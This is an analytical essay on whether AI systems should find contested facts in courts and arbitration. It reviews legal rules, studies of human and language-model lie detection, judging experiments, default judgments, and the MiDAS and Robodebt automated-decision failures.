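A litigant who did find out would have to meet a demanding test. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre*, a trial judge had copied large parts of the plaintiffs' submissions into the judgment. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying invalidates a decision only if a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not think about the issues and decide them independently. Lee expects that a judgment written with AI would probably be invalid under this test. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently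 novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI.

### Social skills and accountability

The most ambitious argument for a ban like Quebec's is that finding facts takes social skills that AI does not have and will probably never have. On this view, a judge first takes the evidence and then assesses it. To take it, the judge talks with parties and witnesses, calms them, notices how they speak and behave, and decides what to ask next. To assess it, the judge must be able to do four things:

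- decide how credible a person is and how reliable an object or document is;
- understand what the evidence says;
- relate it to experience of life;
- explain what would have to be true in the world for the evidence to be right.

Supporters of the argument accept that AI can help with parts of this work. They hold that a language model processes words without understanding them as people do, and that software that labels facial expressions doesn't understand what a witness feels. They think more data or computing power would not remove these differences, because they are differences in kind. A program may write a finding that looks exactly like a judge's, but supporters hold that a judgment also depends on how the judge reached it.

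The argument is most persuasive when applied to hearing witnesses. A judge who hears the mechanic say that he rang from the workshop can ask why the workshop's telephone bill shows no call. His answer, which was not in any file, may settle the case. But a program can ask questions too. A theory of understanding isn't enough to justify excluding it. That would take evidence that a machine's lack of human understanding makes its questions or findings worse than those of real judges, who also misjudge witnesses. The argument also gives little reason to keep people in charge where all the evidence is on paper and nobody will meet the witnesses.

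Another reason for the rule is accountability. Quebec's guidelines describe generative AI as not "subject to any form of accountability", and *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, an AAA article from June 2026, argues that a human neutral brings professional responsibility and institutional accountability that AI does not. An arbitrator must disclose conflicts of interest and can be removed for bias. A judge has to give reasons, which a higher court can review on appeal. This argument doesn't depend on machines being worse at finding facts, so it would still hold if they proved better at it. However, it requires only that a person take real responsibility for the finding, and doesn't explain why that person may not read a machine's analysis first.

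### American law on hearings

In the United States, constitutional due process sometimes entitles people to an oral hearing before the government takes something from them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City was ending people's welfare payments after a caseworker's inquiry. Recipients could object in writing but could not appear before the official who made the decision until the payments had stopped. The Supreme Court held that they must first get a hearing before an impartial decision-maker, where they could speak, bring evidence and question opposing witnesses.

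The Court's reasons are directly relevant to automated forms. It said that many recipients could not write well enough to make their case on paper, and that a person who speaks can adapt to what the decision-maker seems to think important. It called written submissions "a wholly unsatisfactory basis for decision" where credibility is at issue.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) limited this. George Eldridge's disability benefits had stopped after officials reviewed a questionnaire and medical reports. He could have a full hearing only afterwards, with back payment if he won. The Court held that this was enough, and set out three things to weigh:

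1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much a further safeguard would probably reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Court's idea resembles the cost rule for referral, although the Court did no arithmetic. Suppose an earlier hearing would reduce wrong terminations from 10% to 4%, and each wrong termination does $5,000 of harm. The hearing would then prevent $300 of harm per case on average, so on these figures alone it is justified if it costs less than that.

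Eldridge lost partly because disability decisions usually rest on standard reports by doctors, whereas welfare decisions more often depend on whether somebody is telling the truth. The Court accepted that credibility could matter in some disability cases, but said that procedure should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". This supports sorting cases by type, as the AAA does, but it also means that a claimant whose disability case depends on credibility gets a procedure designed for the usual case.

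Both decisions concern hearings, and neither says that a human must preside, because the question did not arise in the 1970s. They also bind the government, not a private body that both parties have agreed to use. Still, an agency that wanted software to decide contested benefit claims would have to explain how a recipient could speak to the software and question the witnesses against her.

### European law on human decisions

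EU law protects human decision-making more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Germany's fully automated tax assessments rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

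The article applies equally to disputed and undisputed facts. It leaves a gap, since an organisation could have an employee approve the program's output and argue that the decision was no longer "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

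The judgment concerned credit scores, but the same reasoning could apply to draft awards. If arbitrators in Europe signed nearly every draft without changing its findings, an individual could argue that the arbitrators drew strongly on the draft and that the program had made the decision. This argument would be difficult for a party who had explicitly consented to the process, and companies could not make it, because the GDPR protects only natural persons.

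The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if a judicial authority uses it to help research and interpret facts and law, or to help apply the law to the facts. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration, are also high-risk if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not. A high-risk system must, among other things, keep records of its operation and allow a person to understand, disregard and override its output. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move the date to 2 December 2027.

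The Act does not forbid programs from assessing evidence. One of its recitals, which explain the law but are not binding by themselves, says that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". A European court could therefore do what Quebec's guidelines prohibit and have a program draft findings on the telephone call, as long as a judge made the decision and could reject the draft.

### Cost and delay

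The usual objection to keeping people in charge is that they are slow and expensive. ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian arbitration company, makes this argument for aiADR, its AI platform for small disputes. The company's president, Allan Stitt, says small disputes have been the hardest to serve well because the cost and time of resolving them didn't make sense. Delay also harms the people waiting. When the Supreme Court decided Eldridge's case, people in his position waited more than a year after losing their benefits for a hearing and a final decision.

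The strength of the objection depends on what the rule covers. Germany's payment order program would be allowed even under a ban as strict as Quebec's, because it assesses no evidence. It could keep processing millions of undisputed claims while judges heard the contested ones, as they do now. Such a ban would therefore add no cost to the present system, but it would give up savings on contested cases, and those savings may become large as the programs improve. A rule requiring a human decision in every case would cost far more. If judges spent only 15 minutes on each of North Rhine-Westphalia's 1.8 million payment order cases, the state would need about 280 judges working 1,600 hours a year each, mostly to confirm that nobody had objected.

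Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that the savings will create two tiers of parties, with full human deliberation for valuable disputes and AI-driven procedures for the rest. This is a fair concern about a rule that sorts cases by value, because a small claim can depend on a witness's honesty as much as a large one. But the comparison has to include people who would otherwise get no decision. A garage that can't afford to sue for 1,800 euros loses the money even if the customer agreed to the work by telephone, and a customer who can't afford to defend himself may pay for work he never ordered.

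The AI Arbitrator does not yet help them because its $2,500 fee, which covers the human arbitrator's pay and the AAA's administration, is more than the repair bill.

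## Letting machines find contested facts

The approaches described so far send disputed facts to a person, on the assumption that people find facts more reliably than programs do. If people are bad at telling who is lying, and a program is no worse, a court gains little from an expensive referral.

Suppose a hearing about the garage's telephone call costs 600 euros more than letting a program decide from the file, and a wrong decision again causes 2,000 euros of harm. Under the cost rule, the hearing is worth the extra cost only if the judge would be right at least 30 percentage points more often than the program.

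### Volokh's test

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that people should assess an AI judge by its output rather than by how it works. If a program diagnoses illnesses reliably, doctors should use it whether or not anyone calls it intelligent, and Volokh thinks the same is true of judging.

He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average practitioners do the same tasks, and a panel scores the results without knowing which are the program's. The program only has to do as well as the average human to pass, because most parties don't get the best judge in the country.

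In Volokh's proposal, the panel would judge legal rulings by how persuasive the opinions are, but findings of fact would be judged by their accuracy. The contestants would get documents, summaries of forensic evidence and recordings of live testimony. Some witnesses would be lying, some telling the truth and some honestly mistaken. The organisers would know what happened, either because conclusive evidence turned up later or because they had withheld some from the contestants. The garage case would qualify if somebody found a recording of the call after the trial.

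Volokh accepts that cases with a known answer may differ from ordinary disputes, but argues that if a program has matched human judges on the cases anyone can check, there is no reason to trust it less than them on the rest. This argument is reasonable only if the two kinds of case are similar. A program might do well where there are plenty of documents to compare and badly where it is one person's word against another's, and disputes of the second kind rarely have a known answer.

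Volokh is also more cautious about facts than about law. He thinks good fact-finding software may be much harder to write than software that argues about legal rules, since it must allow for bias, poor memory and mistaken perception. But a program can compare many days of testimony without the lapses that boredom causes in people, and it may detect signs of lying that people miss. He would start with programs that advise judges on the facts, and consider letting the programs decide them once they had passed the test. Each study below covers part of fact-finding, but none is the test he describes.

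### How well people detect lies

The standard figure for human lie detection comes from *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people. Without special aids or training, these people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truthful statements and 47% of lies.

Suppose the mechanic is lying about the call, the customer is telling the truth, and a judge with these success rates assesses each man separately. The judge would be right about both in 29% of such cases and wrong about both in 21%. In the other half, the judge would believe both men or neither, and would have to use the burden of proof to decide.

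Experience doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reviewed 108 studies and found that judges, detectives and other professionals were no more accurate than students. Confidence wasn't significantly related to accuracy either, so a judge who is certain the mechanic is lying may be no more reliable than one who hesitates.

It is also unclear whether a judge has to see the witness. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, asked 246 people to judge eight accounts of bad experiences, half of them invented. Some participants watched a video, some heard only the sound and some read a transcript, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. An earlier review they cite examined 158 supposed signs of lying and found that nearly three quarters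 had no relationship with it. A program that reads only transcripts may therefore not lose much useful information.

These results don't measure how well courts find facts. Participants in such studies usually have nothing to check a story against, whereas a judge may have an invoice, a telephone bill and a second witness. People's accuracy can also rise to around 70% when they use structured interviews or score a statement's content systematically, according to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025).

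Most of these experiments also use equal numbers of lies and truths, although lies are much rarer in everyday life. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the effects of this choice. An even mix is less artificial in court, because when two accounts are incompatible, at least one must be false. But the false one may be an honest mistake. If the mechanic rang a different customer and has mixed them up, he isn't lying and will show no signs of it.

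### Language models as lie detectors

In Markowitz and Hancock's *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, early language models labeled 67–99% of statements as true, compared with 59–64% for people.

A later model had the opposite fault, labelling most statements as lies whether or not they were true. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was most accurate, at 57.7%, on statements about friends. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, the model detected 85.8% of lies but recognised only 19.5% of truths. With equal numbers of each, it would be right about 53% of the time.

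Markowitz and Levine then ran a larger test, reported in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026). They gave 700 statements to four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The statements included court testimony, hotel reviews, opinions about friends and interviews with students who denied cheating. Each model judged each statement under seven theories of lying, once with access to the research behind the theory and once without, for a total of 39,200 judgments.

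The models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly the human figure. Access to the research made no difference. The choice of theory had a small effect on accuracy, which ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, but a very large effect on how many statements the models classified as truthful. That share was 88% under a theory that people are honest by default and 32% when the models had to look for details that somebody could verify.

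This matters more for a court than average accuracy does. Suppose the mechanic's statement is the only evidence about the call. A program with the first instruction would probably accept it and order payment, while one with the second would probably reject the claim. Whoever writes the instruction is in effect setting a standard of proof, and should have the legal authority to do so.

Some results are better. Markowitz and Levine mention an earlier study in which GPT-4o approached 80% accuracy on statements from real trials, but did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. In their own study, accuracy on one set of cheating interviews ranged from about 30% to 73%, depending on the theory. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) notes that signs of lying vary between individuals and cultures, which makes it hard for a system to apply what it has learned elsewhere.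 A court buying a program for one kind of statement therefore couldn't rely on an accuracy figure from another kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models, so newer models may do better still.

Volokh suggests that several differently designed programs could vote on the facts, like a jury. If five programs were each right 54.6% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right 59% of the time. Programs trained on mostly the same texts would probably share many errors, so the gain would be smaller.

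He also warns that parties could run a public program on thousands of versions of their case to find the one that gets the most favorable result. Lie detection seems especially vulnerable to this because the most accurate theory in the 2026 study treats detail and complications as signs of honesty, and anyone can ask a language model to add both to a false statement.

On this evidence, a program can replace a judge who decides by watching the witness's face, because neither detects deception much better than chance. That is a good reason for judges to stop relying on faces, but it doesn't show that a program can replace the rest of a hearing. The 2026 study left out evidence and confessions, which Markowitz and Levine call the two best ways to detect deception.

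### Weighing a written record

A program may be more useful for checking statements against documents. The closest tests of this come from automated fact-checking, in which a model receives a claim and a set of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compared ten models on identical packets. Their accuracy was 72–85% on one set of claims, 60–80% on a second and 48–72% on a third. No model was best on all three. Among three Qwen models, the largest did best on the first set and worst on the third, so a court couldn't choose a model by size alone.

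*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested a procedure called the Tribunal, which splits the work between several calls to a language model. Ordinary code checks every quotation against its source, and a finding counts only if a second, independent reading agrees with it. These checks are a sensible guard against invented evidence, but the procedure reports a conflict only if findings on both sides pass them, which rarely happened. Of the 958 verdicts it certified, two were "conflicting", although 45 of the 300 claims in the sample had conflicting evidence. A court that used such a procedure would need to know how often the weaker side's evidence had failed these checks.

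Fact-checkers also work with claims made in public. A dispute over whether the customer said "go ahead" on the telephone concerns a private conversation, and the packet might contain only two statements.

### Posner and Saran's experiments

AI has outperformed judges most clearly in studies of applying the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn first ran on 31 US federal judges. The participants acted as appeal judges in a war crimes case. A senior officer had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the legal question was whether he had to have specifically directed his help towards the crimes to be guilty.

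The experimenters varied whether the precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant was remorseful or openly contemptuous of the tribunal. His attitude was supposed to be legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions.

| Precedent supports the conviction | Judges who upheld it | GPT-4o runs that upheld it |
|---|---|---|
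| Sympathetic defendant | 40% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 100% | 96% |

The judges' percentages are based on only a handful of people in each version, but sympathy had a statistically significant effect on the judges overall and no such effect on GPT-4o. In about 10% of cases, a judge's written reasons supported the opposite result from the one the judge chose, a mistake GPT-4o never made.

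Posner and Saran don't conclude that GPT-4o is the better judge. It decided much as law students had in the same experiment, and few people would want law students as judges. Posner and Saran also think that judges sometimes depart from a rule for good reasons.

Every participant received a statement of agreed facts, so nobody had to decide what the officer had done or which witness to believe. GPT-4o worked from a summary of the trial judgment because the full text was too long for the model.

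GPT-4o is an old model, released in 2024. Posner and Saran reran the experiment 14 times with different models and settings, and in 12 the results were still closer to the students' than to the judges'. Some newer models that could read the full documents reacted to sympathy, but not consistently, and one of them was harsher on the sympathetic defendant.

In a second experiment, Posner and Saran (2026, *Silicon Formalism*) gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case, a dispute about a car accident that 61 federal judges had decided for an earlier study. The question was whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas limited part of the injured woman's damages to $250,000, while Nebraska would give her the full $750,000. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a further check, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

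The judges may sometimes have departed from the law deliberately. They applied the limit in 31% of cases, when the law called for it in 46%, perhaps because they thought it unjust to a badly injured person. In half the versions they also had to apply a flexible standard, which arguably left them some discretion. But here too the experimenters supplied the facts, including where the accident happened, where the parties lived and how much the injuries were worth.

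In the garage case, this would mean telling the program that the customer agreed to the extra work and asking what he owes. A program that almost never gets this step wrong is valuable, but its accuracy is a reason to refer only the disputed question, whether the customer agreed, to a judge.

### Questions, documents and inspections

A judge can also go beyond the file. Those who think fact-finding takes human social skills put most weight on questioning witnesses, but judges can order documents, inspect things and notice that something is missing too. A program can already do part of each task:

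| Task | What a program can do | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Question the mechanic | Ask questions by text or voice and follow up on the answers | Make him attend, or have him punished for lying |
| Get the telephone records | Work out which records would help and draft a request | Force the telephone company to hand them over |
| Inspect the car | Examine photographs and video | Take the brakes apart |
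| Notice what is missing | Compare the file with similar cases | Make anyone supply the missing item |

Programs may be most useful for questioning witnesses. One interviewing technique is to hold evidence back until the witness has given a full account. A program could ask the mechanic which telephone he used and at what time, and only then show him a bill with no such call on it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* notes that methods like this are expensive because they require one-to-one interviews or people to score transcripts. A language model could do both cheaply. But the models in Markowitz and Levine's 2026 study only read finished statements, so their 54.6% result is weak evidence of how a program would do if it could ask questions.

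Volokh calls deciding whom to interview and what to ask "a different problem" that needs a different kind of program. That was fair in 2019, but a single language model can now read the file, draft the questions and respond to the answers. Someone would still have to test whether its questions bring out the truth as often as a judge's do.

Whether a program detects a gap in the evidence depends on which records it can access. Suppose the garage normally gets customers to confirm extra work by text message, and this file contains no such message. A program with access to the garage's other jobs would detect the omission. It would have no basis for doing so from the invoice and the two statements alone, though a local judge who had heard ten cases against the same garage might notice that the message was missing.

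The right-hand column is mostly about legal powers, which a more capable model would also lack. A legislature could let a judge sign summonses and disclosure orders that a program drafted. It could also give the program those powers directly, but Volokh thinks AI judges in the US federal courts would generally require a constitutional amendment. Inspecting the car, however, requires somebody to go to the workshop. A judge would usually appoint an expert for that, and a program could recommend one.

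All of this favours a human only if the human would actually do it. An arbitrator who may consider only the parties' submissions can't question the mechanic or order the telephone records. To be fair, the program should be compared with the procedure the parties would otherwise get. For a bill of 1,800 euros, that may be a judge reading the same papers for twenty minutes.

### Whether the parties would accept it

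A program could find facts accurately and still fail to settle disputes if the losing parties refused to believe its findings. People may also accept an inaccurate finding because it is well written. Volokh thinks the public may not trust a fact-finding program unless its findings come with explanations, even though explanations aren't needed to show that the program is accurate.

Some evidence suggests that acceptance will be hard to win. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* describes people who wrongly rejected a program's judgment that someone else was lying. A customer whom a program had called a liar would presumably be harder to convince. Lawyers' reluctance to be the first to try the AI Arbitrator suggests similar doubts, even though a human arbitrator makes the final decision. Neither example directly measures how parties would respond to findings made entirely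 by a machine.

In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that the plausible reasons an AI system gives for a decision may not be what produced it. That is a serious problem for a losing party who wants to know why the program accepted the mechanic's account. The same problem arises with human judges. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's attitude influenced the judges, but none mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

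Posner would still leave close cases to people: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." The law settles a tie on a question of fact without a coin flip, because the garage loses if the evidence about the call is evenly balanced. But someone must first decide whether it is evenly balanced, and Posner's preference for a human applies to that decision too.

Volokh suggests beginning with arbitration, where both sides can choose whether to take part. A consumer group and a business group could agree on test cases and the results they would expect, and endorse a program only if it produced those results. For repair bills, a motorists' association and a garage trade body could use old disputes in which a recording or a later confession had settled what happened. The customer would then have some reason to trust the program before he knew whether it had accepted his account.

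## Whether silence can be treated as agreement

When a court waits for an objection and none arrives, it usually enters a default judgment, a decision against the party who did not respond. That is the right result if the party had nothing to dispute. But if she had a defence and never raised it, the court has missed a dispute. A program that compares the parties' accounts can't detect that dispute either, because it has only one account.

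In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 claims involve a disputed material fact. If 700 defendants never answer and 10% of them have a good defence, the court misses 70 disputes before any detector runs. The other 130 disputes are among the 300 answered claims, so even a perfect detector would find only 65% of the total. Raising a detector's recall from 90% to 95% would find six or seven more disputes, while getting replies from half of the 70 silent defendants with a good defence would reveal 35 more.

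The 10% is an assumption. A court can't read the true figure from its files, because the people it concerns have said nothing.

### Debt lawsuits in the United States

Defendants in American debt collection suits usually don't respond. Creditors filed up to 4.7 million of these suits in 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025), and filings kept rising through 2025. Pew's *Effects of Debt Lawsuits on Civil Courts—and Consumers—Obscured by Lack of Data* (2020) reported that, where data were available, courts issued default judgments in more than 70% of debt suits. That figure is several years old, but in later data from Oregon, the Debt Collection Lab, a research project, found that fewer than 4% of defendants file an answer.

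Courts often don't examine a claim further once the defendant fails to appear. An interviewee told GBH (2026), a public broadcaster in Boston, that in most such cases the decision-maker "just sort of rubber stamps" whatever the creditor asks for. Massachusetts then adds 12% interest a year to the judgment.

Many reasons for not responding have nothing to do with agreement. Some people don't know about the debt. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) describes a woman in Michigan who lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill she didn't know she owed. Others get the papers but don't recognise the company suing them, because the original creditor has sold the debt. Debt Collection Lab's *One-Sided Litigation* puts the share of California debt defendants without a lawyer at 95–99%, and these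 people have to work through confusing forms on their own. Some courts also charge a fee to file an answer, which people sued over unpaid debts may not be able to afford.

Benefit recipients face similar obstacles. *Automation in Social Security* (Carney, 2020) mentions people who can't find or upload old documents, have an unreliable internet connection, or lack the stamina to seek an independent review. Others presumably don't open the letter because they fear officials. None of this research measures how many people each reason affects. Some defendants surely stay silent because they owe the money and see no point in replying.

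### Michigan's MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a program called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. The most detailed account is in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling in a lawsuit by five of the people it accused. The process went as follows:

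1. Mismatch. The program compared benefit claims with the wages that employers reported. Where the agency lacked weekly figures, it could spread a total evenly over the period, so a person who lost her job in the middle of a quarter seemed to have earned wages while claiming benefits.
2. Questionnaire. The program sent the claimant multiple-choice questions, online or by post. The agency had redesigned the form, and the new version left out both the facts behind the suspicion and the warning that silence would lead to a finding of fraud.
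3. Deadline. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper.
4. Default. If no reply came, the program recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers produced the same result, even from a claimant who said that she had not meant to give false information.
5. Penalty. The claimant had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
6. Collection. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the agency demanded payment, then took tax refunds and wages.

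In a response to auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) described the questionnaire as a way to resolve "conflicting information regarding a material fact". So MiDAS did detect disputes, much as a system that compares accounts would, but it wrongly treated a missing reply as resolving them. It also could not assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake, so at step 4 it used the missing reply in place of evidence.

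The questionnaire often had little chance of reaching anyone. The program looked back six years, and according to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, another opinion in the same litigation, it sent some questionnaires to dormant online accounts and failed to send others at all. Teddy Broe, one of the plaintiffs in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), had stopped using his account when his benefits ended. When he found out and appealed, the agency initially rejected his appeal as late. Grant Bauserman objected in time after the agency accused him in December 2014, but it still took his tax refund in June 2015, then declared its finding void that September.

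The agency later reviewed the cases. A figure of 93% wrong comes from the first batch, in which reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported. The final results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The fraud cases of the period involved 49,910 people. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases, and the agency reviewed 62,784 in which nobody had appealed:

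| Who made the original finding | Cases without an appeal | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, reviewers reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70% of those that people had left unchallenged. Checks of so many unchallenged cases are rare, and the result is strong evidence against treating silence as agreement. It doesn't show that 70% of these people owed nothing, because the agency said that most of them had received benefits they weren't entitled to, though without intending fraud. Reviewers also reversed findings that relied on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some reversals reflect insufficient evidence more than proof of innocence.

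In 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit and agreed to suspend collection and review its findings. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy. In July 2022 the state's Supreme Court held that people could seek damages for violations of their right to due process under the state constitution. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The group was small partly because an earlier ruling had excluded anyone from whom the state first took money before 9 March 2015. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit rejected federal claims against two supervisors because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown a breach of clearly established law.

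### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government's Robodebt scheme took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the fortnightly income they had reported while on benefits. Anyone whose figures differed had to explain why. If they didn't, the government recorded a debt, which it could recover from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

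Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. Her annual income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would calculate that she had A$13,000 of unreported income while on benefits. To clear herself, she would have to find payslips that might be several years old.

Her benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight. The average isn't evidence of that, and her silence could not make it evidence. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026) recounts that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government kept pursuing these debts even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt.

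A Royal Commission found in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation, but that the proposal put to Cabinet falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. It also found that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" were apparent by early 2017, almost three years before the government stopped it.

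A first settlement had paid people about A$112 million. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, and Services Australia expects the first payments from it between October 2026 and March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). Wider reform is slower. An independent member of parliament introduced a bill on safeguards for automated decisions in September 2026, according to the parliamentary tracking site OPAX (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*). Some automated welfare penalties under a different scheme were due to resume in late October after more than two years' suspension (Brookes, 2026, *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot*).

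People had to register to get any money from the settlement, and those from whom the government had recovered an unlawful debt could then choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Only about 34% of the group registered. Some of the others could have received little or nothing, but the low rate doesn't show that two thirds of the group agreed they deserved no compensation. The judge treated it as neutral, noting that many of those who hadn't registered plausibly "struggle to deal with any kind of bureaucracy or officialdom".

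### The case for defaults

Creditors still have a good argument for default judgments. A court can't make a debtor reply, so without them anyone could defeat a claim by ignoring it. In the example, 630 of the 700 silent defendants have no good defence, and their creditors would have to wait and pay for hearings that nobody else attends.

Under the cost rule from the discussion of confidence, having a person review all 700 silent cases would at best break even. At 200 euros each, the reviews would cost 140,000 euros, and preventing 70 wrong decisions at 2,000 euros each would save the same amount. To prevent all 70, the reviewer would have to find every defence in files that contain nothing from the defendants. Telephoning all 700 defendants at 10 euros a call would cost 7,000 euros. If the calls brought out half of the 70 defences, they would prevent up to 70,000 euros of harm, less the cost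 of any reviews that followed.

Agencies can add that they are protecting public money. Carr reports that Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that auditors found it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. In Australia, according to Carney, officials had not investigated 93% of the mismatches with tax records because doing so cost too much. Recipients also have duties. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff in the Michigan case, admitted that she had deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

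It also seems reasonable to ask a claimant about her earnings, since she knows them, but her failure to answer within ten days proves very little. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) acknowledged that even employers, who keep payroll records, often failed to send weekly figures when the agency asked for them during its review. The argument for defaults is therefore convincing for a debt that the creditor can document and the debtor can easily reopen, but it doesn't justify a finding of fraud.

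### Proof before default

The most direct remedy is to make the claimant prove its case even if nobody opposes it. In 2026 Virginia and Washington passed laws that require debt collectors to file documents such as a recent statement, the original contract or records of the sales through which they acquired the debt. Courts must check that the documents are accurate and authentic.

A rule like this works only if somebody reads the documents. Pew Charitable Trusts cites research from California, Connecticut and Minnesota, which have similar rules, that suggests courts may not examine the documents thoroughly. Software could help. The Los Angeles Superior Court is working with Stanford University on an AI tool to support people who review debt claims. In preliminary evaluations, the tool cut errors by 53% and review time by 33% compared with unaided review.

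Documents can show that a collector is suing the wrong person or for the wrong amount. Requiring them would also have stopped Robodebt, since an annual total can't prove a fortnightly income. But documents would not help the garage's customer, because the invoice is authentic and only he can say that he never agreed over the telephone to the extra work.

### Checks on the court's own motion

EU law requires courts to look for unfair terms in consumer contracts even when the consumer stays silent. Under Directive 93/13, such terms do not bind the consumer. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), a Spanish bank had applied for a payment order on a car loan that charged 29% interest on late payments, and the borrower had not objected. The EU's Court of Justice held that national law may not prevent a court from examining such a term without a request from either party, if the court has the necessary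 facts and law before it.

Later cases dealt with procedures in which the check might never be made. In *Finanmadrid* (2016), a court official who was not a judge had issued the order, and the Court held that the judge responsible for enforcement must be able to make the check if nobody had made it before. *Profi Credit Polska* (2018) concerned a Polish procedure in which consumers had two weeks to object, had to give their reasons and had to pay three quarters of the court fee. The Court saw a significant risk that they would not object, so their right to object could not replace the check. In *Bondora* (2019), it held that a court handling a European order for payment may ask the creditor for the contract terms, although the application form doesn't require them.

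Under this case law, a consumer who says nothing has not thereby accepted the claim. This also makes automation harder, because a program that never sees the contract, such as the German one, can't check whether the terms are fair. A language model that did receive the contract could probably flag a 29% interest rate for a judge. But a court can largely judge fairness from the contract itself, whereas the garage's contract would not show whether the telephone call took place.

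### Confirmed contact and a record of "unknown"

When only the silent party knows a fact, the court has to reach that party. Pew Charitable Trusts suggests using GPS to verify where a lawsuit was delivered, which would at least show that the delivery took place at the right address. A court could also try another way of contacting the party before entering a default. In Michigan, the agency sent Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires to an address she had left. It later took part of her wages, so by then it could have reached her through her employer. In one batch of cases the agency reviewed, 15% of the reversals resulted from new information people gave when the agency finally contacted them.

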